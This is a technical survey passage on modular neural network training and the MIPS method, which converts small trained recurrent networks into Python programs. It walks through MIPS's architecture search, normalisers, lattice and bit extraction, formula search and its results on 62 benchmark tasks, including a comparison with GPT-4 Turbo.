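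| Noise | Separate | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 4 | 4 |
| α = 1 | 2 | 2.83 |
| α = 2 | 2 | 2 |

With α = 1, separation is better because the mixed version activates two neurons when one would be enough. With α = 0, the noise is equivalent to penalising the squares of the weights, which doesn't distinguish the two versions. The two versions also tie with α = 2, and Qian and colleagues confirmed that this noise produces no modules in a linear network. They show, mainly by experiment, that it does produce modules in networks with a suitable nonlinear function. The effect was strong with a variant of ReLU and weak with S-shaped functions, which level off for large inputs.

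Noise slows training and reduces accuracy, so they replaced it with a fixed penalty that doesn't depend on distance. The penalty is the sum of w²h² over all connections, where w is the connection's weight and h is the activity of the neuron it comes from. This also produced four channels, as did penalising activity alone, though that left some neurons permanently silent. Penalising only the squared weights did not produce the four channels. The L1 result is harder to assess because L1 removed so many connections that the method of counting modules became unstable. In the journal version of the BIMT paper, L1 had scored well for modularity on a similar task with two independent outputs.

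Dropout also led to modules. Qian and colleagues explain that dropout is a form of noise with α = 2, because switching off a neuron with activity h changes its value by h, so the average squared change is proportional to h². This may be why many of the fully connected networks that Filan and colleagues trained with dropout were more clustered than their shuffled copies.

In a harder version of the task, the network also had to blend two of the four quantities, either before or after applying the functions. It blended them only in the first layer when blending came before the functions, and only in the last layer when it came after. It kept four channels everywhere else. A reader could see from the weights at which stage the task combines the two quantities.

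The penalty helps a network find modules, but the amount of data required is still the main obstacle. The number of training examples needed for modules to form grew exponentially with the number of independent functions. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, the network needs examples that lie close together, and the space those examples must fill grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input's range is divided into five parts, four inputs give 625 regions and eight give about 390,000.

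Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, trained directly for clusters, as Filan and colleagues had done with their eigenvalue penalty. They found that pretrained networks were highly "unclusterable", and added an "enmeshment loss" that encourages groups of neurons not to interact. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, automated interpretability measures indicated that the clusters learned smaller, disjoint circuits for different categories. Smaller circuits would be expected from any sparse network, but separate circuits for different categories are better evidence that the clusters divide the work. However, the researchers already had the category labels, and knowing which cluster recognises cats doesn't explain how it recognises them.

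*Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) continued this work with a formal measure of clusterability. It appears to have replaced the 2024 paper, which Golechha withdrew in July 2025, one day after the latest revision of the 2025 paper. Researchers who wanted readable language models later dropped both modules and geometry and relied instead on extreme sparsity, in weight-sparse transformers.

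### Tidy wiring and tidy function

Béna and Goodman drew the boundary between modules by hand, and their modules specialised only when almost nothing connected them. In the networks of Soligo and colleagues, the boundary formed during training and could form where the task divides. The interventions on those networks are the most direct evidence that visible modules can have separate functions. But in a network trained on the key task with a weaker penalty, the modules were already visible while their functions still overlapped. Disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91%, while disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

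Modules can also become tidier because the network does less. As λ increased in the obstacle tasks, the policy networks relied more on the goal and less on the obstacles, and with a very strong penalty they used only the goal's position. An agent can reach a goal by handling each axis separately, but it often can't avoid an obstacle that way, because whether a step to the left is safe depends on the obstacle's position along both axes. A drawing of the simplified network describes that network accurately, but would mislead anyone who used it to explain how a more capable agent avoids obstacles.

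Single neurons inside a module may remain hard to interpret. In the networks of Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues, neurons with similar functions lay close together, but each responded to a mixture of task variables. Nainani worries that BIMT could make neurons harder to interpret, because with fewer in use, each may have to represent several unrelated things. None of these studies measured whether that happened.

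Complete separation doesn't guarantee the intended function either. Qian and colleagues built networks in which two inputs passed through separate modules before being combined, and trained them on the bell-shaped function exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²)), using only examples where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. Most of these networks learned to square each input and were also correct where the signs differ, unlike fully connected networks. But 2 or 3 of every 20 networks with separate modules learned another rule. In its simplest form, each module squares its input but keeps the sign, and the final stage ignores the sign of the total. This gives the correct total when the signs match, but for inputs of 0.5 and −0.5 it gives 0 instead of 0.5. These networks had the same modular wiring as the others and fitted the training data equally well, so the difference could be found only by examining the functions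 inside the modules or testing outside the training range.

*Short excitatory projections promote burst activity and modular functional organization* describes simulated neural circuits that formed strong functional modules even though their connections remained close to random. Adding more short connections was enough, because neighbouring neurons then received more of their input from the same sources. Conversely, the survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) reports that when a network is built from parallel modules, training the whole system on a task isn't enough to make them specialise well.

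## From recurrent network to Python: the MIPS method of 2024

Modular wiring can show where in a network a computation happens, but someone still has to work out the rule that each part follows. Mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis (MIPS) automates this for small recurrent networks. It trains a network on examples of inputs and outputs, then converts it into a Python program without anyone inspecting the network. Eric Michaud, Isaac Liao and colleagues, including Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark from the BIMT project, introduced MIPS in *Opening the AI Black Box*, a February 2024 preprint published in revised form in *Entropy* that December.

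Earlier extraction methods produced a table of states. MIPS also treats the network as a finite state machine, but it looks for bits or whole numbers in the hidden state, so that short formulas can replace the table. The pipeline trains a small network, simplifies its weights, translates its hidden states into these values, and searches for formulas that connect them.

Each task maps one or two lists of 10 or 20 numbers to a new list. In binary addition, for example, the network reads two binary numbers one bit at a time, starting with the lowest bits, and at each step outputs the matching bit of their sum.

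### Searching for a small network

The function f updates the hidden state, and g computes the output. Both are feedforward networks with one to three layers. Every layer except the last applies ReLU, so a one-layer network is linear apart from a constant.

Five numbers describe the architecture: the size n of the hidden state (1 to 128), the widths of f and g (1 to 256 each) and their depths. This gives 75,497,472 combinations. MIPS ranks them by the depth of g, then the depth of f, then n, then the width of g and finally the width of f. Each criterion only breaks ties left by the earlier ones, so if g has the same depth in both, a network with 128 hidden numbers and a one-layer f counts as simpler than one with a single hidden number and a two-layer f.

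For each combination it tries, MIPS trains five networks from different random seeds, for 10,000 or 20,000 steps. The combination succeeds if at least one network gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 examples. The loss for an error e is ½ log(1 + e²), which Michaud and colleagues found more stable than the squared error. An error of 100 adds 10,000 to a squared loss but only 4.6 to this one, so a few large errors can't dominate training.

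The search starts at rank 65,536, which seems to correspond to a linear network with two hidden numbers, and moves up the ranking until a combination succeeds. The paper gives the step as 2^(1/4), presumably meaning that each rank tried is about 1.19 times the one before. A binary search then finds the lowest rank that works by repeatedly halving the gap between the last failure and the success.

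For binary addition, the search ended with two hidden numbers, a two-layer f with four inner neurons, and a linear g, for a total of 33 weights and biases. If the steps work as described, the upward sweep would first try 28 networks with a linear f, which cannot do the task because the rule for carrying isn't linear. It would then fail with one hidden number and one inner neuron, and probably succeed at the next step, with 25 hidden numbers and 242 inner neurons. About 21 halvings would reduce the network to its final size. The whole search would train about 250 networks.

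A binary search is only guaranteed to find the lowest success if every higher rank succeeds too, and this ranking doesn't guarantee that. When g is linear, its width has no effect, so moving up the ranking takes the width of f from 1 to 256 over and over again. The result for binary addition is in fact slightly larger than necessary. Let s be the sum of the two input bits and the carried bit, and let r be the ReLU function. Then

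new carry = r(s − 1) − r(s − 2)

output bit = r(s) − 2r(s − 1) + 2r(s − 2),

which needs only three inner neurons.

The smallest hidden state is also not always the easiest to read. For the parity of the last two bits, the search found a network with one hidden number and 229 inner neurons in f, while for the last three bits it found one with two hidden numbers and only five inner neurons. The program extracted from the first network stores two bits, so the network must have packed both into one number. The strict ranking places a network with fewer hidden numbers first, however wide its f is. On other tasks, the size of the hidden state is easy to explain. To output the number from k steps earlier, the network needed k + 1 hidden numbers, one for the current input and one for each of the k before it.

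Perfect accuracy must mean accuracy after rounding, because the network for bitwise OR, which outputs 1 if at least one of two bits is 1, is entirely linear, and no linear function computes OR exactly. The best linear fit gives 0.25, 0.75 or 1.25 when the number of ones is 0, 1 or 2, and all three round to the right answer. Each output is off by 0.25, which gives a loss of 0.0303, the figure Michaud and colleagues report. The extracted program instead checks whether the sum of the bits is above zero. It gives the same answers as the network only because rounding adds a sharp threshold to the network's linear output.

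### Changing the basis without changing the output

Even a minimal network usually has weights that look random, because many sets of weights produce the same behaviour. MIPS therefore applies five transformations, called normalisers, always in the same order. They mainly use the freedom to mix hidden neurons. Suppose that

f(h, x) = Wh + Vx + b,

and that g begins by computing Uh + c. For any invertible matrix A, one can replace W with AWA⁻¹, V with AV, b with Ab and U with UA⁻¹. The hidden state starts at zero, and at every step the new network's hidden state is A times the old one. When g reads it, UA⁻¹ cancels the factor A, so the output doesn't change.

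The first normaliser, whitening, rescales the hidden space so that the hidden states vary equally in all directions. Its only purpose is to make the next calculation numerically stable, and the next step undoes the rescaling.

That step puts W into Jordan normal form, which separates the hidden variables as far as possible. In the mixed version of the running-total network, all four recurrent weights were ½. This matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0, so it preserves the state along one direction of the hidden space and erases it along another. With these two directions as axes, W again has a 1 in one corner and zeros elsewhere. One coordinate holds the total and the other the latest input, up to scale.

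Some matrices can't be reduced to fully independent variables. A network that stores the last two numbers moves the latest one into the previous one's place at each step, so one variable depends on the other. Because the old content is gone after two steps, W² is zero even though W is not. No diagonal matrix has this property. The Jordan form also allows 1s just above the diagonal, which link such variables into a chain. When variables rotate into one another, as in a simulation of a mass on a spring, the normaliser keeps a 2×2 block of real numbers to avoid complex numbers.

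Small errors in a matrix can change its exact Jordan form. Suppose training produces the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (δ, 0), where δ should be zero but is 0.0001. This matrix has two different eigenvalues, 0.01 and −0.01, and its eigenvectors are nearly parallel, which makes them poor axes. MIPS therefore treats small differences as zero, with a tolerance of 0.7. This is safe if the true eigenvalues are whole numbers, as they are for sums and delays, but it could merge the eigenvalues 0.5 and 1 in a network that keeps both a fading average and a running total.

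The Toeplitz normaliser uses the freedom that remains after the Jordan step to simplify V, the weights from the input. Suppose the network that remembers two numbers stores

u = 2 × previous + 3 × latest

v = 2 × latest.

W already has the right form, because each update sets u to v + 3x and v to 2x. Replacing u with ½u − ¾v and v with ½v leaves W unchanged and makes u the previous number and v the latest. The matrix for this replacement is upper-triangular Toeplitz, meaning it has equal numbers along each diagonal and zeros below the main one.

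De-biasing removes constants that the network adds to the hidden state but does not carry into the next step. If a neuron stores the latest input plus 5, but f never uses that neuron's value, MIPS can remove the 5 from b and add it in g instead. Quantisation then rounds every weight or bias within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

The table compares the programs that MIPS extracted, with and without the normalisers, from a network that sums the last five numbers. Each rule gives the new value of one variable from the old values and the input x.

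| Variable | Without normalisers | With normalisers |
|---|---|---|
| a | −b + c + 190 | x |
| b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | a |
| c | b − e + 8 | b |
| d | −b + e − x + 472 | c |
| e | a + b − e − 187 | d |
| Output | 483 − d | a + b + c + d + e |

Both programs are correct, but only the second is easy to understand. It passes the last five numbers along a queue and adds them up. Michaud and colleagues report that the normalisers sometimes also determined whether MIPS could extract a correct program.

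The Jordan step requires a linear f. (The main text states this condition for g, but the appendix and the algebra show that it applies to f.) If f is nonlinear, as in binary addition, MIPS calculates W as though the ReLU functions were absent. The change of basis still preserves the output if A goes into the last layer of f and A⁻¹ into the first layers of f and g. However, a simple W no longer guarantees that the network's variables are separate.

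### Finding whole numbers in the hidden state

The inputs and outputs are whole numbers or bits, so only the hidden state is continuous. With discrete inputs and a limited number of steps, a network can reach only finitely many hidden states, so one could write f and g as tables. MIPS records the hidden states for the training examples and looks for a pattern in their positions.

When a network stores whole numbers, its hidden states often form an integer lattice, a regular grid of points. The grid is usually slanted, stretched and shifted, and it has gaps because some combinations of numbers never occur in training. MIPS has to find a matrix A, a shift b and a list of whole numbers k for each point so that h = Ak + b. (A and b here are not the matrix and bias from the change of basis.)

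In one dimension, A is the spacing of the grid. Suppose the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The distances between pairs of points are 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6, and the largest number that divides them all is 1.5. The points are therefore

1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2.

The point for 3 would be at 4.7, but it doesn't occur in the data. The shift is partly arbitrary, since 1.5 × {0, 1, 3, 4} + 1.7 gives the same points.

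MIPS finds the common divisor with Euclid's algorithm, which divides one number by another, then divides the divisor by the remainder, and so on. For 6 and 4.5, the first remainder is 1.5, which divides 4.5 exactly, so the algorithm stops. But hidden states are never perfectly spaced. If the distances are 5.99 and 4.52, the remainders are 1.47, 0.11, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01, and the resulting grid is so fine that any set of points would fit it. MIPS therefore stops when a remainder falls below a threshold. It also limits how much error builds up by using only hidden states from a small region.

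Neither the right threshold nor the right region is known in advance, so MIPS tries many combinations and keeps the lattice with the shortest description. The description length is the sum of log(1 + |k|²) over the points, plus a penalty for the distance between each point and its place on the lattice. In the example, a spacing of 0.1 also fits the four points exactly, as 0.1 × {17, 32, 62, 77}. Its description length is 29.5, compared with 8.4 for a spacing of 1.5, so MIPS selects the coarser lattice.

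### From lengths to cell volumes

In two dimensions, the area of any parallelogram with corners at lattice points is a whole multiple of the smallest cell's area, so Euclid's algorithm works on areas. In higher dimensions, the same method uses volumes.

Suppose that the vectors from one hidden state to three others are (6, 0), (5, 3) and (1, 3). The determinant of two vectors gives the area of the parallelogram they span. This area is 18 for the first and second vectors, 12 for the second and third, and 18 for the first and third. The greatest common divisor of these areas is 6, so the smallest cell has an area of 6, although no two of the original vectors span such a cell.

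To find one that does, MIPS fixes (1, 3) and calculates the areas that (6, 0) and (5, 3) form with it, which are 18 and 12. It then repeatedly divides the larger area by the smaller, and the quotient is the number of times it subtracts the vector with the smaller area from the other. Since 18 = 1 × 12 + 6, it subtracts (5, 3) once from (6, 0), which gives (1, −3). Since 12 = 2 × 6 + 0, it subtracts (1, −3) twice from (5, 3), which gives (3, 9). That vector is a multiple of (1, 3), so MIPS drops it. The remaining vectors, (1, −3) and (1, 3), span a cell with an area of 6.

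The last step shortens the vectors by adding or subtracting whole multiples of one another, which doesn't change the area. Adding (1, 3) to (1, −3) gives the shorter vector (2, 0). The final basis is (2, 0) and (1, 3), and every hidden state now corresponds to a pair of whole numbers.

Many bases describe the same lattice, and the shortest one may not consist of the variables a programmer would choose. The published program for summing the last two numbers stores their sum and 99 minus the latest number, rather than the two numbers themselves. The program that repeats the current number stores 99 − x, then outputs 99 minus the stored value. These constants come from the position and direction of the lattice, not from the task.

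If f is linear or nearly so, MIPS can read the basis from the weights. Leaving out the bias, the hidden state after t steps is

h_t = Vx_t + WVx_{t−1} + W²Vx_{t−2} + …,

so whole-number inputs always produce whole-number combinations of the vectors V, WV, W²V and so on. In a network that remembers two numbers, only V and WV are clearly different from zero, and these two vectors form the basis. In general MIPS keeps the longest vectors.

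MIPS accepts a lattice if its reconstruction error is below a threshold, on a scale where 0 is a perfect lattice and 1 means no structure. According to Michaud and colleagues, any threshold from 0.01 to 0.1 would have given the same results.

### Turning clusters into bits

If the hidden states form tight clusters and the number of clusters is a power of two, MIPS can treat each cluster as a combination of bits. In the network for binary addition, about 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four clusters at the corners of a slanted parallelogram. Four clusters correspond to two bits, but the clusters are unlabeled, so MIPS tries every way to assign the labels 00, 01, 10 and 11 and keeps the assignment that produces the shortest program.

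There are 24 assignments, but many differ only in the order of the bits or in whether a 1 or a 0 means "yes". Apart from that, there are just three:

| What the two bits store | What the program has to do |
|---|---|
| Output bit and carry | Output the first bit and use the carry in the next step |
| Carry, and whether the output bit differs from it | Combine both bits to produce the output |
| Output bit, and whether the carry differs from it | Combine both bits to recover the carry at every step |

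All three give correct programs. In the last version, the rule for the second bit depends on both stored bits and both inputs, and takes twelve cases to write out. Storing the output bit and the carry gives the shortest program, so MIPS chooses that assignment.

The clusters in other bit tasks did not always form a parallelogram, and some looked random. MIPS still works in these cases because the labels depend only on which cluster follows which, while the lattice search depends on the clusters' positions. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a neat arrangement is less useful for bits because the operations that follow are nonlinear.

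Clusters can also contain distinctions that the task doesn't need. Bitwise AND requires no memory, since the output depends only on the sum of the two input bits. Yet the published program stores two bits and updates one of them with a six-case rule that depends on the previous state. The program has four states, one each for the sums 0 and 2, and two for the sum 1. The previous state determines which of those two the program enters, but the choice never affects the output. The program is correct, but a reader could easily conclude that the task involves memory.

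### From tables to formulas

Once every hidden state has a label, f and g become tables of whole numbers or bits, and MIPS searches for a formula for each variable separately.

For bits, it can always write a formula that lists every row of the table in which the result is 1 (the disjunctive normal form). If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, it also writes the function in terms of their sum, and then keeps the shorter version. In binary addition, the new carry depends on the old carry and the two input bits:

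| Old carry + input bits | Output bit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The new carry is 1 when the sum of the three bits is greater than 1. A case-by-case formula for it has four cases with three conditions each. The output bit is the exclusive or (XOR) of the same three bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

The method does worse when the order of the inputs matters. In one task, the network multiplies two bits at each step and tracks whether the running total of the products is odd or even. A programmer would write the update as the old bit XOR (first input AND second input). MIPS returned the full list of four cases because it cannot express one part of a formula symmetrically and another part differently.

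For whole numbers, MIPS first checks whether the function is linear. If so, it fits the coefficients by linear regression and rounds them. Otherwise, it uses the brute-force search from AI Feynman, which tries formulas in order of length. The formulas are built from variables, constants, addition, subtraction, multiplication, remainders and six operations on a single number, such as the absolute value, adding 1 and testing for zero. A formula passes if it is correct on 100 data points. If the search finds nothing within the time limit, MIPS inserts the formula "a", so the program runs but gives wrong answers.

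Finally, MIPS inserts the formulas into a template that contains the loop and the starting values. With clearer names than MIPS's single letters, the program for binary addition is:

```python
def add(first, second):
    digit, carry = 0, 0
    result = []
    for i in range(10):
        x, y = first[i], second[i]
        digit, carry = carry ^ x ^ y, carry + x + y > 1
        result.append(digit)
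    return result
```

The symbol ^ means XOR. The program is a ripple-carry adder, which adds in base 2 the way people add on paper. To add 3 and 6, it reads 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 0 (lowest bits first, leaving out the remaining zeros). It outputs 1 with no carry, 0 with a carry, 0 with a carry, and then 1. The result, 1, 0, 0, 1, is 9. The training didn't specify a carry, but the network needs one because the carry is the only information about earlier bits that affects later output bits.

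### Proving the adder correct

Michaud and colleagues also verified this program formally. They translated it by hand into Dafny, a programming language with an automated theorem prover, and added statements of what must hold before, during and after the loop. The central one, inside the loop, is that the stored bit equals the carry from the previous position. Dafny then proved that the result matches ordinary addition for all 10-bit numbers.

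The paper describes this as a proof that the program adds any binary numbers, but both the program and the proof fix the length at ten bits. A computer could check all 2^20 pairs of such numbers, about a million, in seconds. The proof is more useful as a demonstration of the route from network to verified code that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023. Someone still had to write the translation and annotations by hand, and to know what the program was supposed to do.

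### Where the cost grows

Michaud and colleagues describe MIPS as free of search, because the network learns the program during training. Training does replace the search through whole programs, but MIPS still searches through architectures, labels for clusters and formulas. The number of labellings grows fastest. With b bits there are 2^b clusters and (2^b)! ways to label them:

| Bits | Clusters | Labellings | Without reordered or inverted bits |
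|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 | 840 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 5.4 × 10^10 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.6 × 10^35 | 6.9 × 10^31 |

At a million labellings per second, a search over four bits would take about eight months. Skipping equivalent labellings would cut that to 15 hours, but five bits would still take too long. This may be why MIPS found a program for the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four. A program for the last four needs 16 states, compared with eight for the last three, because it has to keep the three latest bits for the next step as well as the current answer.

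The search covers formulas of at most six symbols, counting each variable, constant or operation as one. With two variables and no constants, the building blocks allow about 65,000 such formulas, and each further symbol multiplies the number by nine or ten. The absolute difference |a − b| needs four symbols. The smaller of two numbers is a − (a − b)H(a − b), where H is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. That takes ten symbols, and there are about 530 million formulas of that length.

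The lattice finder scales better. Michaud and colleagues report that it typically needs only a few runs of Euclid's algorithm, and a lattice can have thousands of points without needing more labels, because its geometry determines the labels. MIPS therefore handles a hidden state that holds several large numbers more easily than one that holds four bits.

### Small networks, not modular ones

MIPS looks for small networks, but it doesn't measure modularity, give neurons positions or penalise long connections. *Opening the AI Black Box* doesn't cite the BIMT paper, even though Liu and Tegmark worked on both. Its only link to sparse training is a remark that a small L1 penalty sometimes made the lattice easier to find by aligning it with the axes of the hidden space. This fits the running-total example, where an L1 penalty favoured the version with a separate neuron for each variable. The paper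 doesn't report how often the penalty helped or how strong it was.

BIMT would probably add little at the sizes where MIPS works. The network for binary addition has only two hidden numbers and four inner neurons, so there is little wiring to rearrange. For linear networks, the normalisers already separate the variables after training, without reducing accuracy. BIMT made most networks slightly less accurate, but MIPS needs perfect accuracy after rounding and hidden states close enough together to form clear clusters.

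Modules could help more with larger hidden states, because they would divide the search for labels. If a network stored four bits in two modules of two bits each, MIPS could label each module's four clusters independently, which would take 24 + 24 = 48 attempts instead of 2 × 10^13. Liu, Khona and colleagues had shown in *Growing Brains* that BIMT can be applied to recurrent networks, but Michaud and colleagues don't report combining it with MIPS.

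## Which of the 62 benchmark tasks MIPS solved

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 small tasks, and it produced a correct program for 32. *Opening the AI Black Box* counts a task as solved only if the program gets every answer right. Most of the solved tasks need only a linear network, and nearly all the failures involve nonlinear rules.

### How the benchmark was built

Michaud and colleagues wrote the list of tasks by hand, aiming for a varied collection that an RNN could in principle learn. They kept at most six tasks from any group of similar ones, such as the sums of the last two, three or four numbers. They favoured majorities, minimums, maximums and absolute values because they expected ReLU networks to learn these more easily than other nonlinear rules.

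They then dropped every task on which no RNN reached 100% accuracy, so the 52% success rate measures how often MIPS can extract a program from a network that has already learned the task. The chance of getting a program for a new task is lower, because training may fail first. The size of the difference is unknown because the paper doesn't report how many tasks they dropped.

The success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Four families reached the limit of six tasks each: copying a number from earlier in the list, adding up the last few numbers, adding in different bases, and keeping a running total modulo some number. MIPS solved all twelve tasks in the first two families but only two of the twelve in the other two.

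### The 32 successes

| Kind of task | Solved tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, apart from a constant | Copy the current number or the one 1 to 5 steps back; shift bits; invert bits; running total; sum of the last 2 to 7 numbers; difference of the last two; motion of a free body, under gravity and on a spring | 19 |
| Bits, remainders and comparisons | XOR, OR, AND; binary addition; parity of the last 2 bits, the last 3 bits, all bits and all zeros; parity of a running dot product; running total modulo 3; whether the last two numbers are equal | 11 |
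| Absolute values | Of the current number; of the difference between the last two | 2 |

MIPS solved 21 of the 23 tasks for which the architecture search selected a network with both f and g linear. It solved only 11 of the other 39, where at least one of the two functions was nonlinear. This fits the method's design, since the normalisers can fully separate a network's variables only when f is linear.

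The mechanics tasks are the most interesting of the linear ones. In the gravity task, each input is a force on an object, gravity subtracts 1 from it, and the network must output the object's position. The published program starts with a = 72 and b = 513, and for each input x it computes

new a = a − x + 1

new b = −a + b + x + 71

output = new b − 513.

This looks obscure, but 72 − a is the velocity and b − 513 is the position. With those substitutions, the program becomes:

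```python
def gravity(forces):
    velocity, position = 0, 0
    positions = []
    for force in forces:
        velocity = velocity + force - 1
        position = position + velocity
        positions.append(position)
    return positions
```

The program for the spring is equally correct, but it stores the last two positions instead of the position and velocity a physicist would choose. It computes each new position as the latest position, minus the one before it, plus the input.

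For many of the 19 linear tasks, linear regression on the examples could find the rule without training an RNN, because each output is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs so far, plus a constant. For the sum of the last five numbers, regression would return five 1s, which is the complete rule. For the spring, it would return the repeating pattern 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, but someone would still have to work out that storing two positions is enough to generate it. MIPS adds more on the spring than on the sums because it also finds which values the program must store.

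### Where programs and networks differ

A program that matches its network on every test can still behave differently outside the tested range. For the running total modulo 3, MIPS returned the rule (a + b) % 3, which is correct for whole numbers of any size. The network had one hidden number and 149 inner neurons. Each ReLU neuron can add one bend to a graph, and the remainder changes direction twice in every three whole numbers, so the network can be correct on at most about 225 consecutive inputs.

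Michaud and colleagues formally verified only one of the 32 programs, the binary adder, and only for 10-bit numbers. The Dafny code compares the program's result with Dafny's own addition of 10-bit vectors. Both discard a carry out of the highest bit, so 1,023 + 1 gives 0, and the proof covers addition modulo 1,024. The other programs have only passed tests, although a reader can check many of them, such as the gravity program, with a few lines of algebra.

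### The 30 failures

The table groups the failed tasks and gives the size of each network's hidden state. GPT-4 Turbo is the language model used for comparison, and the last column shows how many of these tasks it solved.

| Failed tasks | Number | Hidden numbers | Solved by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in bases 3 to 7 | 5 | 2 each | 1 (base 6) |
| Running total modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 5 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 67 | 0 |
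| Binary division by 3, 5 and 7 | 3 | 2, 4, 4 | 1 (by 3) |
| Most frequent of two, three and four values | 3 | 1, 4, 21 | 1 (two values) |
| Running minimum and maximum | 2 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Difference of two absolute values | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Detect even numbers, count them, detect squares | 3 | 5, 4, 48 | 1 (detect even) |
| Parity of the last 4 bits; whether the last 3 or 4 bits alternate; parity of the number of bits read | 4 | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2 |
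| Palindromes and balanced parentheses | 2 | 18, 1 | 1 (palindromes) |
| Dithering (reducing a row of grey pixels to black and white) | 1 | 81 | 1 |
| Motion in a magnetic field | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Of the 30 networks MIPS failed on, 25 had hidden states of five numbers or fewer, so large hidden states are not the main obstacle. Choosing ReLU-friendly tasks did not help much either. The RNNs learned all eight tasks built on majorities, minimums, maximums or absolute values, but MIPS extracted a program from only two of those networks. Michaud and colleagues did not expect MIPS to solve palindromes or dithering.

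Michaud and colleagues name two main ways in which MIPS fails. The first is noise or nonlinearity in the hidden state. Their example is the task of outputting |current| − |previous|, a formula with only five symbols, which is short enough for the search to find. The hidden states lie close to a lattice, but MIPS assigns the wrong whole number to a few of them, so the table it builds contains errors. A person could still guess the rule from the table, but MIPS accepts a formula only if it fits all 100 data points it checks. If 1% of the entries are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no error, and if 5% are wrong, the chance is 0.6%. Michaud and colleagues suggest training on a smaller range of numbers to reduce the errors.

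The second is continuous computation, which Michaud and colleagues illustrate with the majority tasks. To report whether 0 or 1 has occurred more often, a programmer would keep a counter that goes up for each 1 and down for each 0. A network can instead use unevenly spaced hidden values, such as 1, 1.5 and 1.75 for leads of one, two and three. The sign still gives the right answer, but no regular grid maps these values to successive whole numbers. Michaud and colleagues say that supporting variables that hold decimal numbers would probably help.

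### Formulas that were too long

The limit of six symbols per formula probably explains further failures, although Michaud and colleagues don't list it as a failure mode. In base-3 addition, the natural rule for the output digit is (carry + x + y) % 3, which takes seven symbols, and the rule for the carry takes eight. The limit doesn't affect binary addition because MIPS treats it as a problem about bits, for which it can always write out every case.

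Long division has the same problem. To divide a binary number by 3, a program reads the bits from the left and keeps a remainder r. At each step, it computes t = 2r + bit, outputs 1 if t is at least 3, and sets r to the remainder of t divided by 3. For 67, which is 1000011 in binary, the values of t are 1, 2, 4, 2, 4, 3 and 1. The output is 0010110, or 22. The program is short, but updating the remainder takes seven symbols. The running minimum and maximum need about ten.

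The four nonlinear formulas the search found have two to five symbols. Allowing one or two more symbols would make the search perhaps ten to a hundred times longer, which seems feasible, so some of these failures may be easy to fix. But a longer search would help only if the hidden variables were also extracted cleanly, which is less certain.

MIPS failed on running totals modulo 4 to 8. Formula length can't explain this, since (a + b) % 8 is no longer than (a + b) % 3. The networks differ more than the formulas, because the modulo 3 network kept its total in one hidden number, whereas the modulo 8 network used 67 for only eight possible totals. MIPS has to find a formula for each variable it extracts, and there may be no short one. A smaller network may exist, because the architecture search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest that works.

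MIPS can label clusters with bits only if the number of clusters is a power of two, which may be another obstacle. To report whether the last three bits alternate, a program must keep the last two bits and the current answer. If the last two bits are equal, the answer is always 0, which gives two states. If they differ, the answer can be 0 or 1, which gives four more. A network that keeps only what it needs therefore has six clusters, apart from any special states at the start, and six is not a power of two. A network that stored all three bits would be easier for MIPS to read, even though it would keep more than it needs.

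MIPS's failure on balanced parentheses is disappointing because Weiss and colleagues had already shown why a state table is unsuitable for the task. The RNN learned the task with a single hidden number, which could be the counter a programmer would use. But the program also has to remember whether the count has ever fallen below zero, which it can do with one number by leaving the count at −1 once it gets there. That update takes ten symbols when written directly in MIPS's operations.

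MIPS failed on two tasks with linear networks, possibly for different reasons. In the magnetic task, the simulation multiplies the object's speed by √2 at every step even without an input, so the speed grows 32-fold in ten steps. The effects of small errors in the weights grow with it, which may spoil the lattice. The other task is to output whether the number of bits read so far is odd or even. The network ignores its input and needs only the rule a = 1 − a. It had one hidden number and no measurable error, and the paper doesn't explain why MIPS failed on it. Michaud and colleagues remark that many of the failures were narrow, and this may be one of them.

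Some of the tasks may also be hard for reasons not specific to MIPS. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from a specially designed transformer and also failed on division by 3, balanced parentheses and the magnetic field. They report that MIPS had perfect accuracy on the maximum and minimum of the last two numbers, but neither task is on the published list. The list does include the running maximum and minimum, and MIPS failed on both.

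### The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo

Michaud and colleagues gave the same 62 tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI described as its latest model in January 2024. For each task, they showed the model an input list x and an output list y, each of length 10, from the RNN's training data. They asked it for a formula that turns x into y, then for Python code that implements the formula and tests it on the two lists. A separate program extracted the code and ran it. The model had three tries at each task, at its default temperature so its answers could vary, and they counted the task as solved if at least one program was correct.

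| | Solved by GPT-4 Turbo | Not solved by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by MIPS | 19 | 13 |
| Not solved by MIPS | 11 | 19 |

The 13 tasks that only MIPS solved include binary addition, four of the parity tasks (if the dot product is included), and all three mechanics tasks it solved. Of the 11 that only GPT-4 Turbo solved, several are easy to write with Python's built-in functions, such as finding the running minimum and maximum or checking for palindromes, whereas MIPS has to build everything from a few arithmetic and logical operations.

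The two methods solve 32 and 30 of the 62 tasks individually, and 43 together. Michaud and colleagues describe them as highly complementary, but both methods solve 19 of the same tasks, slightly more than the 15 or 16 expected if their successes were unrelated.

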